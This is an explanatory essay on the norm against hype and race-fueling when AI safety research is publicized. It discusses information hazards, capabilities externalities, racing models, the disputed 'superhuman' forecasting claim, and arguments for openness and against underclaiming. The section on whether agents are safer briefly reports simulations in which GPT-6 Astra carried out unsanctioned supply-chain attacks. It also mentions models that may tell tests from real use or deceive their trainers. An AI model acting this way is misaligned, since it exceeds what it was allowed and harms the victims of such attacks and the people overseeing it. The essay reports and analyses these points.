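# The norm against fueling AI hype or racing when publicizing safety research

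## What the norm asks and where it comes from

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or a loss of human control. Much of it involves finding out what current systems can do, because people can't guard against abilities they haven't noticed. But if a team publishes a finding that a model can break into a company network, network defenders get a warning, and investors and rival developers also learn that the technology works. Some safety researchers therefore follow an informal norm that people who publicize safety work should not advertise what AI systems can do or intensify the competition to build them.

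The norm has no standard wording, and people who invoke it often mix two complaints. One is about hype, meaning claims that make AI seem more capable, or closer to some ability, than the evidence supports. The other is about racing, in which developers cut safety work or move faster because they fear a rival will be first. Hype can feed a race, but so can a sober, accurate result, so it helps to split the norm into two rules. The accuracy rule forbids exaggeration, and the race rule forbids spreading even true claims in ways that draw money or rivals into a race.

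The accuracy rule is ordinary scientific honesty, and few researchers would dispute it. The race rule is much more demanding, because following it can mean delaying, softening or withholding something true and interesting. The two can also pull against each other. A researcher who deliberately plays down a result in order to cool the competition has obeyed the race rule and misled the public. (Strictly, the accuracy rule as worded here only forbids overclaiming. But the reason for having it, that people need to know where the technology stands, counts just as much against understatement.)

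### Harm from true claims

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) catalogued the ways true information can do harm. One of them, the attention hazard, closely fits the race rule. It exists when merely drawing attention to a potent idea or fact increases risk, even if the idea is already public. Bostrom reasons that someone who wants to do damage has countless methods to choose from and must work out which is the most promising. If defenders constantly talk about viral attacks, an attacker can infer that viruses are worth a closer look than explosives or chemical weapons. The better defenders focus on their worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to attackers.

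Bostrom distinguishes an attention hazard from an idea hazard, where the general idea is enough on its own to create the risk. Knowing that a nuclear bomb is possible, even without a blueprint, makes it more likely that somebody will try to build one and succeed. In these terms, the first announcement that a model can do something new would be an idea hazard, and later articles about it would be attention hazards.

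The concept needs some adjustment to apply to AI competition. Bostrom's typical adversary wants to cause harm, whereas a rival developer wants a better product and the harm comes from rushing to build it. But the developer, like the adversary, has to work out which options are worth pursuing. It has a limited number of engineers and chips, and its managers can learn where to put them from somebody else's publicized success.

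Bostrom's paper covers only true information, so his term "attention hazard" describes what the rule against fueling a race is meant to prevent, but doesn't apply to hype. He did not try to weigh the harms of information against its benefits. He also warned that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices the concealment will infer that the secret is valuable. Anyone who cites him as an authority for keeping quiet is relying on only part of what he wrote.

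### Capabilities externalities

People usually trace the norm to two works from 2022. Both involve Dan Hendrycks, who was then finishing a doctorate at Berkeley and later became executive director of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Hendrycks and Woodside's *Pragmatic AI Safety* (2022) is a sequence of forum posts in which the two propose that safety researchers adopt the working habits of mainstream machine learning. One of its three pillars is that safety research at scale should avoid "advancing capabilities in the name of safety". Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, worked the idea out in more detail. (An x-risk, or existential risk, is one that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential.)

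Hendrycks and Mazeika start from general capabilities, which are abilities useful across many tasks, such as reasoning, planning and prediction. Greater general capabilities can make a model safer, because it makes fewer mistakes, but also more dangerous, because it can do more damage. Their paper includes a figure comparing three models. A researcher starts with model A and wants a better score on some safety metric. Models B and C both have a better score, but B has the same general capabilities as A, while C has greater ones. B is a fairly clear gain. It is hard to tell whether C is, because its extra intelligence may cancel the improvement in the metric. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the increase in general capabilities that came with C's better safety score a capabilities externality.

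The distinction matters because many respectable safety goals lead to models like C. Truthfulness is one of their examples. A model can become more truthful by being more honest, better calibrated (its confidence matches how often it is right), or more knowledgeable. Knowing more is a general capability, so researchers who want a clear safety gain would do better to work on honesty and calibration. Training a model on what users prefer has a similar flaw because users prefer smarter models.

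Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to report how much a method improves both the safety metric and some stand-in for general capabilities, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test in which models sort photographs into categories. Their example is anomaly detection, the task of noticing inputs unlike anything in the training data. Ordinary image classifiers get better at this as their accuracy rises, so a team could announce safety progress when it had only built a better classifier. Hendrycks and Woodside extended this trend to a perfect classifier and got an anomaly detection score of only about 88%, on a scale where guessing gives 50%, so improving classifier accuracy alone would not have solved the safety problem.

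These recommendations stop short of a ban. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend improving the balance between safety and capabilities, and offer avoiding externalities altogether as the more cautious option. They say that capabilities are not bad in themselves and that humanity will eventually need them. Hendrycks and Woodside allow that a capabilities advance might someday be worth making if safety work could no longer progress without one.

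### From what research adds to what announcements do

In the paper's short passage on racing, Hendrycks and Mazeika write that some research teams may argue that they have the purest motives and must therefore get ahead of everyone else. They reply that a reliably sustained lead is "highly dubious", and that even a team with one might reduce more risk by spending its resources on safety research. The passage is about what a laboratory should build and does not discuss announcements.

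An appendix contains the x-risk sheet, a 15-item questionnaire on how a paper affects existential risk. In item 8, "Competitive Pressures", authors state whether their safety approach trades off strongly against intelligence, other general capabilities or economic usefulness. Hendrycks and Mazeika's reason for including it is that a method with such a tradeoff will not survive competition unless regulators require it. The item therefore covers how competition can keep safety methods from being used, which is a different problem from publicity for safety research fueling a race.

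Item 10 comes closer. It has authors argue against their own work by naming a way in which it "hastens general capabilities or the onset of x-risks". An author could answer by describing the press coverage the paper is likely to get, but the item's explanation doesn't suggest this. The next four items all concern the content of the research, such as whether it helps with reasoning, planning or other familiar capabilities goals.

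Neither the paper's argument nor its questionnaire contains a rule about publicity. The paper's reasoning covers published techniques that other people use to make their models more capable. The norm extends that reasoning to published claims, which can convince an investor or a manager that something is possible or profitable and lead them to commit money and staff to it. The extension is natural because Hendrycks and Mazeika insist that indirect causes count, and their list of contributing factors for authors to consider includes "competition pressures."

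But the extension loses the most practical part of the original advice, which is a way to measure the effect. A researcher can test a model on ImageNet before and after applying a safety method. No comparable test can show how much an article sped up a competitor, who might have learned the same thing a month later from somebody else. Anyone applying the race rule has to rely on judgement, with some help from formal models of racing.

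### What Hendrycks has and has not said about hype

When Hendrycks and Woodside mention exaggeration elsewhere in the sequence, they are concerned about credibility. They compare talk of human-level AI to that of nuclear fusion, with its long history of overpromising, and note that leading researchers associate discussion of existential risk with sensationalist media stories. If anything, these remarks support the accuracy rule. In a later post, they give a "capabilities externalities analysis" for each of a dozen research areas. They judge, for instance, that research on the inner workings of models was not affecting capabilities at the time. The analyses are about methods, and the post includes no rule on hype.

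The policy of the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks went on to lead, likewise concerns the choice of research. In a statement of principles on its *CAIS AI Safety Research* page, the Center says it does not pursue research that improves safety by improving a model's general capabilities. The page also lists several capability benchmarks that the Center helped to make, including *Humanity's Last Exam* and the *Remote Labor Index*, which measures how far AI can automate remote work. So whatever Hendrycks thinks about publicity, he does not rule out publishing measurements of what AI can do. This is in some tension with the race rule, since Hendrycks and Mazeika observe that good benchmarks spur large research efforts, and a capability benchmark presumably spurs capability research.

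Hendrycks has written more about racing itself. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists AI race dynamics as one of four categories of risk. A Lawfare interview with Hendrycks about *Superintelligence Strategy*, his 2025 paper on national security, includes the argument that a Manhattan Project for AI looks fragile because no side can count on a substantial lead. This is advice for states. These works support attributing to Hendrycks a policy on what to research and a general concern about races, but readers have added the rule about how to publicize research.

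### The limits the authors set

Hendrycks and Woodside argued against applying their own principle too strictly, and wanted researchers to be "precautious but not self-defeating". They conceded that even safety research with no capabilities externality could bring existential risk closer, because companies are more willing to deploy systems that people regard as safe. But they judged this effect very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. They also accepted that any discussion of existential risk may draw attention to AI, and therefore investment. They wrote that hypersensitivity to such effects "proves too much", because it would be a reason to give up on safety or to confine knowledge of it to a select few.

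This passage rules out a version of the race rule under which any contribution to interest in AI is a decisive objection, but not one under which it is a consideration to weigh against others. The passage is also about discussing risk in general, and a rival learns far less from an essay on extinction than from a demonstration that a particular model can do a particular job. A defender of the race rule could therefore accept the whole passage and still want capability demonstrations kept quiet.

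The two favoured outreach. They thought that a public desire for safety, or fear of its absence, could make AI systems safer, and that a public dismissive of safety could add to the pressure to win the AI race. But they did not want outreach so extreme that it turned machine learning researchers against the subject. Hendrycks had already argued in the Alignment Newsletter that the main safety discussions could not stay inside the small effective altruism community, and that over a third of machine learning researchers should be working on safety. Recruiting that many would require open outreach.

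He acted on this view in 2023, when the Center published a 22-word statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Hendrycks described the statement as a "coming out" for some industry leaders. A critic quoted in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype* called it "self-serving hype". Whether or not the critic was right, the accuracy rule applies to warnings as well as boasts, because a company that overstates the danger of its product also overstates the product's power.

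### One finding, three ways to tell it

Suppose a safety team finds that a new model can complete a software task that would take a skilled engineer two days. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts. The task came with automatic tests to check the result, and an engineer spent an hour on the setup.

The team could give the press the headline "AI now does the work of software engineers". This would break the accuracy rule, because one task with a 30% success rate doesn't show that. It would probably also break the race rule, because a reader at an investment fund would conclude that AI had made a leap. The headline "AI does two days' work before lunch" could be literally true of the three successes, so it might satisfy the accuracy rule. But it is no better under the race rule, because it carries what Bostrom calls an evocation hazard, the risk that a vivid presentation sets off psychological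 reactions that dry prose would not.

The team could instead publish an accurate report that gives the success rate, the help the model had and what went wrong in the seven failures. This would satisfy the accuracy rule. The race rule is harder to apply, because competitors will believe a careful report more readily than a boast and may learn more from it. The effect depends largely on what they already knew. If several public models can handle tasks of this length, the report draws a little more attention to a familiar fact. If this model is the first, learning that it is possible could be enough to prompt other developers to try. The team can reduce that risk by leaving out whatever a competitor could copy, such as the prompts and tools that raised the success rate from one in ten to three in ten, while keeping the numbers that the public needs. Hendrycks and Mazeika do something similar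 when they single out honesty as the part of truthfulness to work on and leave general knowledge to others.

Finally, the team could report privately to the developer and the government. This option follows the race rule best, since it attracts no investors and alerts few rivals. But the developer is itself a competitor and may treat the result as encouragement, and officials may conclude that their country has to get ahead. An inflated private briefing also misleads its readers just as a headline does, and no outside researchers can correct it. Other safety teams and working programmers never hear of the finding, and this loss grows into a chilling effect if silence becomes the habit. If the story leaks, the secrecy may make a 30% success rate look much bigger than it is.

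The headline is easy to reject under either rule. But the rules alone can't settle the choice between the public report and the private one, which also depends on how much rivals would learn and what everyone else would do with the information.

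## The case for restraint in publicity

Supporters of restraint argue that when people learn from a published result that something is possible, or that customers will pay for it, investors fund it and engineers move to work on it. Rival developers then conclude that they are behind, so they release sooner and spend less time testing, and the leader does the same to stay ahead. Even if every developer would prefer a slower, safer race, each might refuse to slow down alone.

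In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, counts the launch of ChatGPT among the events that most accelerated AI, because it drew many billions of dollars into the field. He also quotes the writer Sebastian Mallaby on Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind. Irving knew that OpenAI had unreleased language models more than ten times larger than GPT-2. He couldn't tell his new colleagues this, but he urged them to catch up, and in 2020 he helped start DeepMind's first large language model.

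Both stories support the claim that developers respond to a rival's success, but neither is about publicity for safety research. ChatGPT was a product anyone could try, and Irving was passing on an insider's judgement. An article about a safety experiment is usually a much weaker signal, so the argument for restraint depends on many small effects adding up.

### A model of cutting corners

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled the last step of the argument, in which competing teams cut safety. Each team has a capability c, its skill at building AI, drawn at random from between 0 and a maximum μ. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

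A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e = 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ = 0.2. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake only by choosing safety just below s − 0.2. Winning that way is worth about s − 0.2 to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard therefore has no reason to race if s is at most 0.2/e. In general, the leader can choose safety as high as Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1, without giving the laggard a reason to race.

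With e = 1, this gives the leader a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With e = 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.4. If the leader tried for 0.6 instead, the laggard could win with safety just under 0.4, and would prefer that to losing, which would be worth only 0.3.

Armstrong and colleagues show that if no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1. For two teams with μ = 1, that means 0.5 when e = 1 and complete safety when e = 0.5. Without knowing capabilities, a team can't tell whether reducing safety would win it the race or only add danger to a race it was already winning.

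The comparison depends on the size of the lead, since a leader who is far ahead can be careful without losing the lead. The table shows the chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas and averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have.

| Enmity and maximum capability | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
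| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. Armstrong and colleagues conclude in their abstract that danger grows as teams learn more about each other, but in the last row public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. They acknowledge this in the body of the paper, where they say that sharing may help when enmity and μ are both low.

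The exception matters because developers are no longer totally ignorant of their own capabilities. In 2013, the three could reasonably say that AI researchers were "effectively ignorant" of them, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. Today's developers test their systems constantly, so publicity can only move them from private knowledge towards public knowledge, and the model has no general result on whether that shift helps or hurts.

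A better argument for restraint is that publicity could attract new teams. The number of teams is fixed in the model, but a larger number means more risk. With public information and e = μ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 83%.

Some of the model's other assumptions are doubtful. It assumes that there is a single winner, that only the winner's precautions matter, and that safety always slows development. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, objected that systems may need some kinds of safety to work in the real world. That is plausible for everyday reliability, since few customers want an agent that deletes their files, but less plausible for precautions against rare catastrophes, because customers may never notice whether a developer has taken them.

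### When disclosure calms a race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of this set-up but added luck. In their model of two competing states, the better performer usually wins, but not always. They define a race's decisiveness as how reliably a small lead brings victory. Armstrong and colleagues had considered only the extreme case, in which the highest score always wins.

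Disclosure has two opposing effects. Rivals may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut back on safety to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is riskier than private information only when decisiveness is high. At lower levels, the first effect is stronger. As in the earlier model, states that don't know where anyone stands, including themselves, are at least as safe as states with private information.

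Their historical examples fit the two effects fairly well. Before Sputnik, the United States underestimated Soviet progress on satellites and gave its own programme low priority. The public launch in October 1957 showed that the Soviets were ahead but within reach, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. Supporters of the race rule have this kind of case in mind.

In the missile race of the same period, by contrast, Nikita Khrushchev boasted without proof that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping that the Americans would give up. American planners already feared they were far behind, so they built as fast as they could. By 1961 the Americans had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible disclosure might have prevented this race. The accuracy rule would therefore have helped, but silence might not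 have, because the Americans would still have been guessing.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be highly decisive when the technology builds on an existing one and developers know how to turn effort into progress. That describes much of today's work on language models, so a supporter of restraint could argue that disclosure has become more dangerous as the field has matured. But companies keep overtaking one another without anybody winning outright, which suggests that small leads don't decide very much. Nobody has a good measurement of decisiveness for AI, and Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that it is difficult to quantify.

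What developers believe about decisiveness matters too. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could persuade states to cut corners for no real advantage. (Their example was talk of language models soon leading to human-level AI, which experts then thought was decades away. It has aged badly.)

### Safety work as advertising

Safety researchers also produce material that companies can use to sell models. *Humanity's Last Exam*, which the Center for AI Safety made with the company Scale AI, is a set of very hard questions from many disciplines. It shows the public how fast AI is improving, but it has also become a selling point. The exam's paper, from January 2025, reported a best score of 8% on the full set. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November 2026, reported a score of 74.2% for Fable 5.2 with tools.

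Using the score this way was accurate, so the only possible objection is that it fuels racing. That objection isn't very strong, because Anthropic could have announced the model with other benchmarks, and rivals can test it themselves.

Ngo makes a broader charge, mainly about research, that safety researchers helped all three leading companies build their chatbots. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give answers people prefer. Safety researchers pursued RLHF as a first step towards supervising more capable systems, but it also made models much better products. OpenAI reported that its raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times larger. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

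This is a large capabilities externality, though Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind RLHF, disputes how much RLHF mattered to ChatGPT. Ngo also thinks calling commercial work "alignment" shielded it from criticism. Anthropic's first paper presented building a general-purpose assistant, a forerunner of Claude, as a way to "tackle alignment directly."

Ngo says he isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world. He is more confident that the people involved fooled themselves. Many reasoned that somebody else would do the work anyway, but that person was often another safety researcher reasoning the same way. He calls the tendency to bring about the opposite of one's stated goals "pessimization". A reply post, *"Pessimization" is Just Ordinary Failure*, objects that ordinary mistakes explain most such cases without a special concept.

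The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which works on supervising AI systems, answered Ngo in the comments. This researcher agreed that safety work had made AI more valuable, but thought this was almost inevitable because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. The researcher also thought the discussion lacked a careful account of the benefits, such as the fact that present models could cause a lot of havoc and mostly don't. Ngo replied that much of what had gone well was luck, and that nobody can reliably compare the present with a history in which safety researchers stayed away.

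That reply also weakens Ngo's position, because if nobody can assess the alternative history, nobody can show that restraint would have made the world safer. His criticism of motives could still be right, but a researcher can't use it to decide which results to publicise.

### The "superhuman" forecaster

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety made a claim that was easier for its critics to attack. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, by Phan, Zeng, Hendrycks and two others (2024), announced FiveThirtyNine, a bot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Given a question about the future, the bot searches for news, lists reasons for and against, and produces a probability. On 177 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, it was 87.7% accurate (±1.4 points), compared with 87.0% for the site's crowd. The team called this superhuman because crowds of forecasters generally beat individuals.

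The events in the test had already happened, so the bot's searches had to exclude anything written afterwards. A commenter on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, the LessWrong version of the announcement, searched for the team's example, an Israeli attack on Iran. The top result was dated 2022 but included updates from April 2024. The commenter then checked the bot's code and found nothing that would exclude such an article.

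Danny Halawi, who had built a forecasting system, tried the bot on different questions. Its error score was 0.195, much worse than the crowd's 0.141. Answering 50% every time would give 0.25. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024), asked the bot whether Próspera, a small charter city, would have at least 1,000 people in 2027. The bot gave this a 35% chance, and gave the same chance of 100,000 people a year later.

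FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* criticised this paper and three others. FutureSearch sells AI forecasting, and admitted that a simple bot with superhuman skill would make much of its work obsolete. It accepted that AI could already beat average or even experienced forecasters, but thought it very unlikely that any system had matched the crowd. It reported that a Twitter thread on the superhuman claim had over 500,000 views within two days.

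The announcement did include a long paragraph on the bot's limits, with the caveat that "superhuman" didn't mean better in every respect. The LessWrong version was worded more softly, introducing FiveThirtyNine simply as "an AI forecasting bot". Hendrycks kept defending the superhuman claim against critics. Metaculus invited him to enter a bot in its live tournament, where nobody can look up the answers, and offered to pay the computing costs.

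On the evidence available in 2024, the headline broke the accuracy rule. A tie with the crowd on 177 questions would have been weak support for the word "superhuman" even without the leaks. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) later listed leaks of this kind as a general reason to distrust such tests. The team also hoped that developers would "quickly" build forecasting bots into frontier models, which openly invited them to add a capability. One commenter on the EA Forum copy of *AI forecasting bots incoming* called the work "a hype-driven approach to research", and another on LessWrong expected the damage to the work's reputation to spread to AI safety as a whole.

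AI forecasting has improved a lot since then. The Forecasting Research Institute has announced that several models are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, whose business is superforecasting, disputes the comparison, which uses human forecasts from 2024. But even if the institute is right, the 2024 announcement was still hype, because the evidence available then didn't support it.

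### Warnings as hype

Critics of hype want restraint for a different reason. They think warnings about future AI make present systems look stronger than they are. A hospital manager who hears that AI may soon escape human control could easily conclude that today's models can be trusted to triage patients. Organisations then rely on AI for work it does badly, and politicians worried about extinction give less attention to the resulting harm.

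In *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, Thais (2024) holds AI researchers responsible for much of the hype. One example is the claim that a model understands language when it has only done well on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Thais also notes that critics of AI, like its developers, describe it in magical or "superhuman" terms.

Thais defines hype broadly, as any claim or story about AI's capabilities without rigorous empirical or theoretical support. Thais considers the expectation of human-level AI in the near future perhaps the most common unscientific belief about AI. Safety researchers can reply that this standard rules out almost any warning, because nobody can run a reproducible experiment on a system that doesn't exist yet. By the time the evidence met the standard, the warning might be too late. They can also answer much of the complaint by saying plainly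 what present models can't do. That is easy in a long paper, but the Center's 22-word statement on extinction had no room for it.

Thais called self-driving cars perhaps the most over-hyped AI technology, citing Elon Musk's 2015 description of the problem as almost solved. Musk was wrong by years. But in November 2026, *Fortune* reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. City planners who had dismissed self-driving cars because of Musk's exaggeration would have been unprepared.

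### Keeping ideas private

The strictest version of the norm covers ideas as well as announcements. Its supporters want safety researchers to discuss new ideas about AI only with other researchers they trust. They argue that far more people and money go into building powerful AI than into making it safe, so an idea that is useful for both will mostly help the builders. The outcome depends on whether the safety work is finished first, so a publication that speeds up both kinds of work can leave the world worse off.

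These supporters would also keep quiet about ideas that are already public, because drawing attention to a dangerous idea can increase the risk from it, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. Calling an idea dangerous doesn't help, since that advertises its power. They concede that secrecy would slow safety research and that no good system for private sharing exists. They advise researchers without trusted contacts to keep quiet, or to write about how to reason well instead.

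One objection to restraint is that it might slow safety research more than capabilities research. A large company can circulate ideas among its own staff, while an independent researcher who keeps quiet loses both collaborators and critics. The Anthropic team leader who replied to Ngo made the related point that alignment and capabilities questions are hard to separate, so researchers who avoid the capabilities questions do worse science, and those who study them in secret hold back everybody else.

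Secrecy also hurts the people who practise it. Another commenter on Ngo's essay described an early 2023 retreat of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague. The group discussed several easy ways to make language models more capable, such as letting them write out their reasoning, and chose not to publish any. It then had trouble keeping staff and raising money. The commenter observed that people get almost no credit "for steps not taken."

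Someone else proposed publishing a hash of each secret idea, a short code that would later prove the author had written it down. But a hash can't show that the idea was any good. The author would have to do a lot of writing and perhaps some experiments to show that, all for an idea they don't intend to use.

Ngo praises the independent researcher Janus for making this kind of sacrifice. She knew about chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason in steps before it answers, more than a year before it became mainstream. As Ngo understands it, she didn't publicise it widely because she worried about accelerating capabilities. Her restraint may have slightly delayed the other people who found it, but it also delayed any safety researchers who would have wanted to study how models reason.

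## The case for speaking openly about capabilities

Supporters of openness think people are more likely to mishandle AI when they don't know what it can do. Paul Christiano set out this view in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), when he ran the Alignment Research Center, a safety research organisation. Its evaluations team, ARC Evals, was testing whether language models could do dangerous things without human help, and wanted a wider debate about how much to publish. Christiano encouraged the team to share its tasks, results and observations about what particular systems did well or badly. He also supported sharing small design improvements if they were hard to separate from the results. He accepted that this might attract investment, but thought it would still reduce risk considerably.

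Christiano's main reason for speaking openly about capabilities was that underestimating AI is dangerous. A company that thinks its model is weak won't spend much on protecting it from theft. Even a cautious company can fail if it assumes, for instance, that a model can't tell a test from real use. Governments also respond to what AI can do, and he expected evidence about capabilities to influence policy more than it influenced investment. He guessed that realistic improvements in understanding could reduce risk "by tens of percent."

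Christiano thought the harm from faster progress would be much smaller than the benefits. People who build language models already know roughly what they can do, so published results mostly inform outsiders. People eager to build such models were already short of chips, money and trained staff, so a few more would add little. One person's silence also rarely keeps a useful idea from being found. Janus kept chain-of-thought prompting fairly quiet, but it appeared several times independently within two months of GPT-3's release. Christiano's "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times the harms, though he admitted the benefits were hard to quantify.

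### Spending time now to save it later

Christiano also doubted that faster progress now always leaves less time overall. He was thinking of agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task over many steps. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they were neglecting agents, somebody could later make existing models much more capable with a modest investment, and progress would jump at a dangerous moment. Christiano calls this an overhang. Working on agents early would use up the easy improvements before then.

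Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would later give back half a day. A later day is worth more, because researchers can study systems closer to the ones they worry about, and governments are paying attention. If it is worth twice as much, the trade breaks even (0.5 × 2 = 1), and if it is worth three times as much, the trade gains the equivalent of half a day now. But he was sympathetic to estimates anywhere from 0 to 0.9 for the time returned. At 0.2, a later day would have to be worth five days now for the trade to break even.

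The argument works only for neglected areas. If every kind of progress speeds up by a day, as Christiano notes, powerful AI arrives a day sooner and none of that time is recovered later. Agents are no longer neglected, because companies now compete to sell them, so the argument is much weaker than it was in 2023. It also assumes, as one reader objected, that the next jump in ability won't itself be catastrophic.

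### Are agents safer?

Another reason Christiano worried less about speeding up agents was that he thought they were an unusually safe kind of AI. The agents of 2023 broke a job into smaller tasks and wrote out their steps in ordinary language, so a person could follow what they were doing. At each step, the model chose something that a person would probably approve of. A well-designed agent could also use a small model for work that would otherwise require a large one, and Christiano thought smaller models were less likely to deceive the people training them. Even so, he was unsure whether improving agents was good on balance, and he strongly discouraged anyone from doing it as a way to improve safety.

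Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the discussion of the post there. He expected developers to train agents from start to finish on complicated tasks, which would make them hard to audit. He also expected models to do more of their reasoning internally. Christiano replied that this kind of training would probably make "at most marginal differences" to performance, and offered to bet that written reasoning and tool use would matter more and more.

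Both were partly right. Written reasoning and tools did become central, but largely because developers trained models on tasks with checkable results, and the gains were substantial. The resulting agents also don't reliably stick to steps that people would approve of. In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. Such attacks reach a victim through software or suppliers the victim trusts.

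This undercuts Christiano's premise about agents, but his conclusion doesn't depend on it. He told a commenter that either of two beliefs was enough reason to accept sharing: that this kind of agent is relatively safe, or that knowledge of capabilities is valuable in general. Habryka rejected the claim about agents but still guessed that sharing was good overall.

### Asking the people who worry

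Christiano said he would have more doubts if a majority in some relevant community turned out to oppose sharing. Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, soon surveyed one such community about her plan to fund better measurements of what language models could do in the real world. She expected the work to bring superhuman AI closer, and she worried about the unilateralist's curse: when many people can each take a risky step alone, the one who most overestimates its benefits is likely to take it. She wrote to 47 experienced people working on existential risk from AI and received 30 replies, which she reported in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study LLM capabilities* (Cotra, 2023). Eleven people thought the funding would be positive, 14 leaned that way, four had no idea and one leaned negative.

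Even if all 17 people who didn't reply were against it, 25 of the 47 would still be in favour. But Cotra chose whom to ask, and she said in her email that she expected the benefits to outweigh the harm. She is also married to Christiano, one of the respondents, and for that reason she barred ARC Evals from applying for the money. Eleven of the 30 respondents described their first instinct as torn.

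Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, feared that tests for dangerous abilities would give people a false sense of security, and he thought nobody had a workable plan for what to do once a test found one. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, reports that several benchmarks from its 2023 funding call have already helped test frontier models before release. The benchmarks are therefore useful to testers, but this doesn't settle Soares's question of what anyone would do with an alarming result.

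### Playing AI down

Researchers can also misinform people by making AI sound weaker than it is. Sam Bowman, then at New York University, called this underclaiming. In his 2021 paper *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, first titled "When Combating Hype, Proceed with Caution", he found many examples in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language.

In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that a simple program could alter a reading test so that leading models failed it and people didn't. The best model's score fell from 81 on the original test to 39 on the harder of two altered versions. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on that version, making about half as many errors as the best 2017 model. Yet in 2020 the linguist Tal Linzen cited the 2017 result to support a claim about "current deep learning systems". The newer model still scored 20 points lower on the altered test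 than on the original, so Linzen may well have been right that current systems were brittle. But a reader who looked up the citation would have got a badly outdated idea of how brittle they were.

Critics of Bowman's paper agree that such citations mislead, but many of the researchers he criticised probably weren't trying to fight hype. Some were proposing a fix for the old weakness, so they had a reason to make it look current. Others copied a standard citation without checking it. Bowman has conceded that his account of their motives was a little too charitable. Relaxing the norm against hype won't do much to reduce underclaiming if most of it comes from carelessness and self-promotion.

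Understating what AI systems can do causes the same harm whatever the motive. Suppose a company's hiring software is both useful and biased. If researchers tell the manager that the software doesn't understand language, and the manager can see that it works, the manager will probably ignore their correct warning that it is biased. Bowman also worried that people who underrate current systems won't prepare for better ones. He sampled ten conference papers from 2021 that analysed language models, and none covered a model released after the summer of 2019. Five studied only BERT, a model from 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a newer model scored 96%.

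Bowman suggests anyone who reports a failure should say which model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was meant to trick it. He doesn't propose a matching rule for successes, because developers usually make sure a new model keeps the old one's abilities, while the old one's failures often disappear. The advice has become more important as models improve faster, since a failure from last year may already be out of date.

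### Who goes quiet

A norm of silence mostly affects the people who take it seriously. Safety researchers who worry about racing hold back their findings, while companies keep advertising. The public then hears about AI mainly from people with something to sell, and so do officials outside the few agencies with their own testers. Researchers who aren't sure whether a result is sensitive may find it easiest to say nothing. This discourages them from publishing bad news as well as good, because an experiment showing that a model misbehaves usually also shows what it can do.

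The launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 gives an idea of what the public would be left with if safety researchers did not speak openly about capabilities. In The National's *OpenAI unveils world's most intelligent model Astra with cyber security in focus* (2026), OpenAI promised that "anything you can do on a computer, Astra can do for you, fast". It also called Astra its "most aligned model yet". Later that month, AISI published its finding about supply-chain attacks. OpenAI's alignment claim and AISI's finding could both be true, since the two organisations may have measured different behaviour, but a customer who had read only OpenAI's claim would have missed something important.

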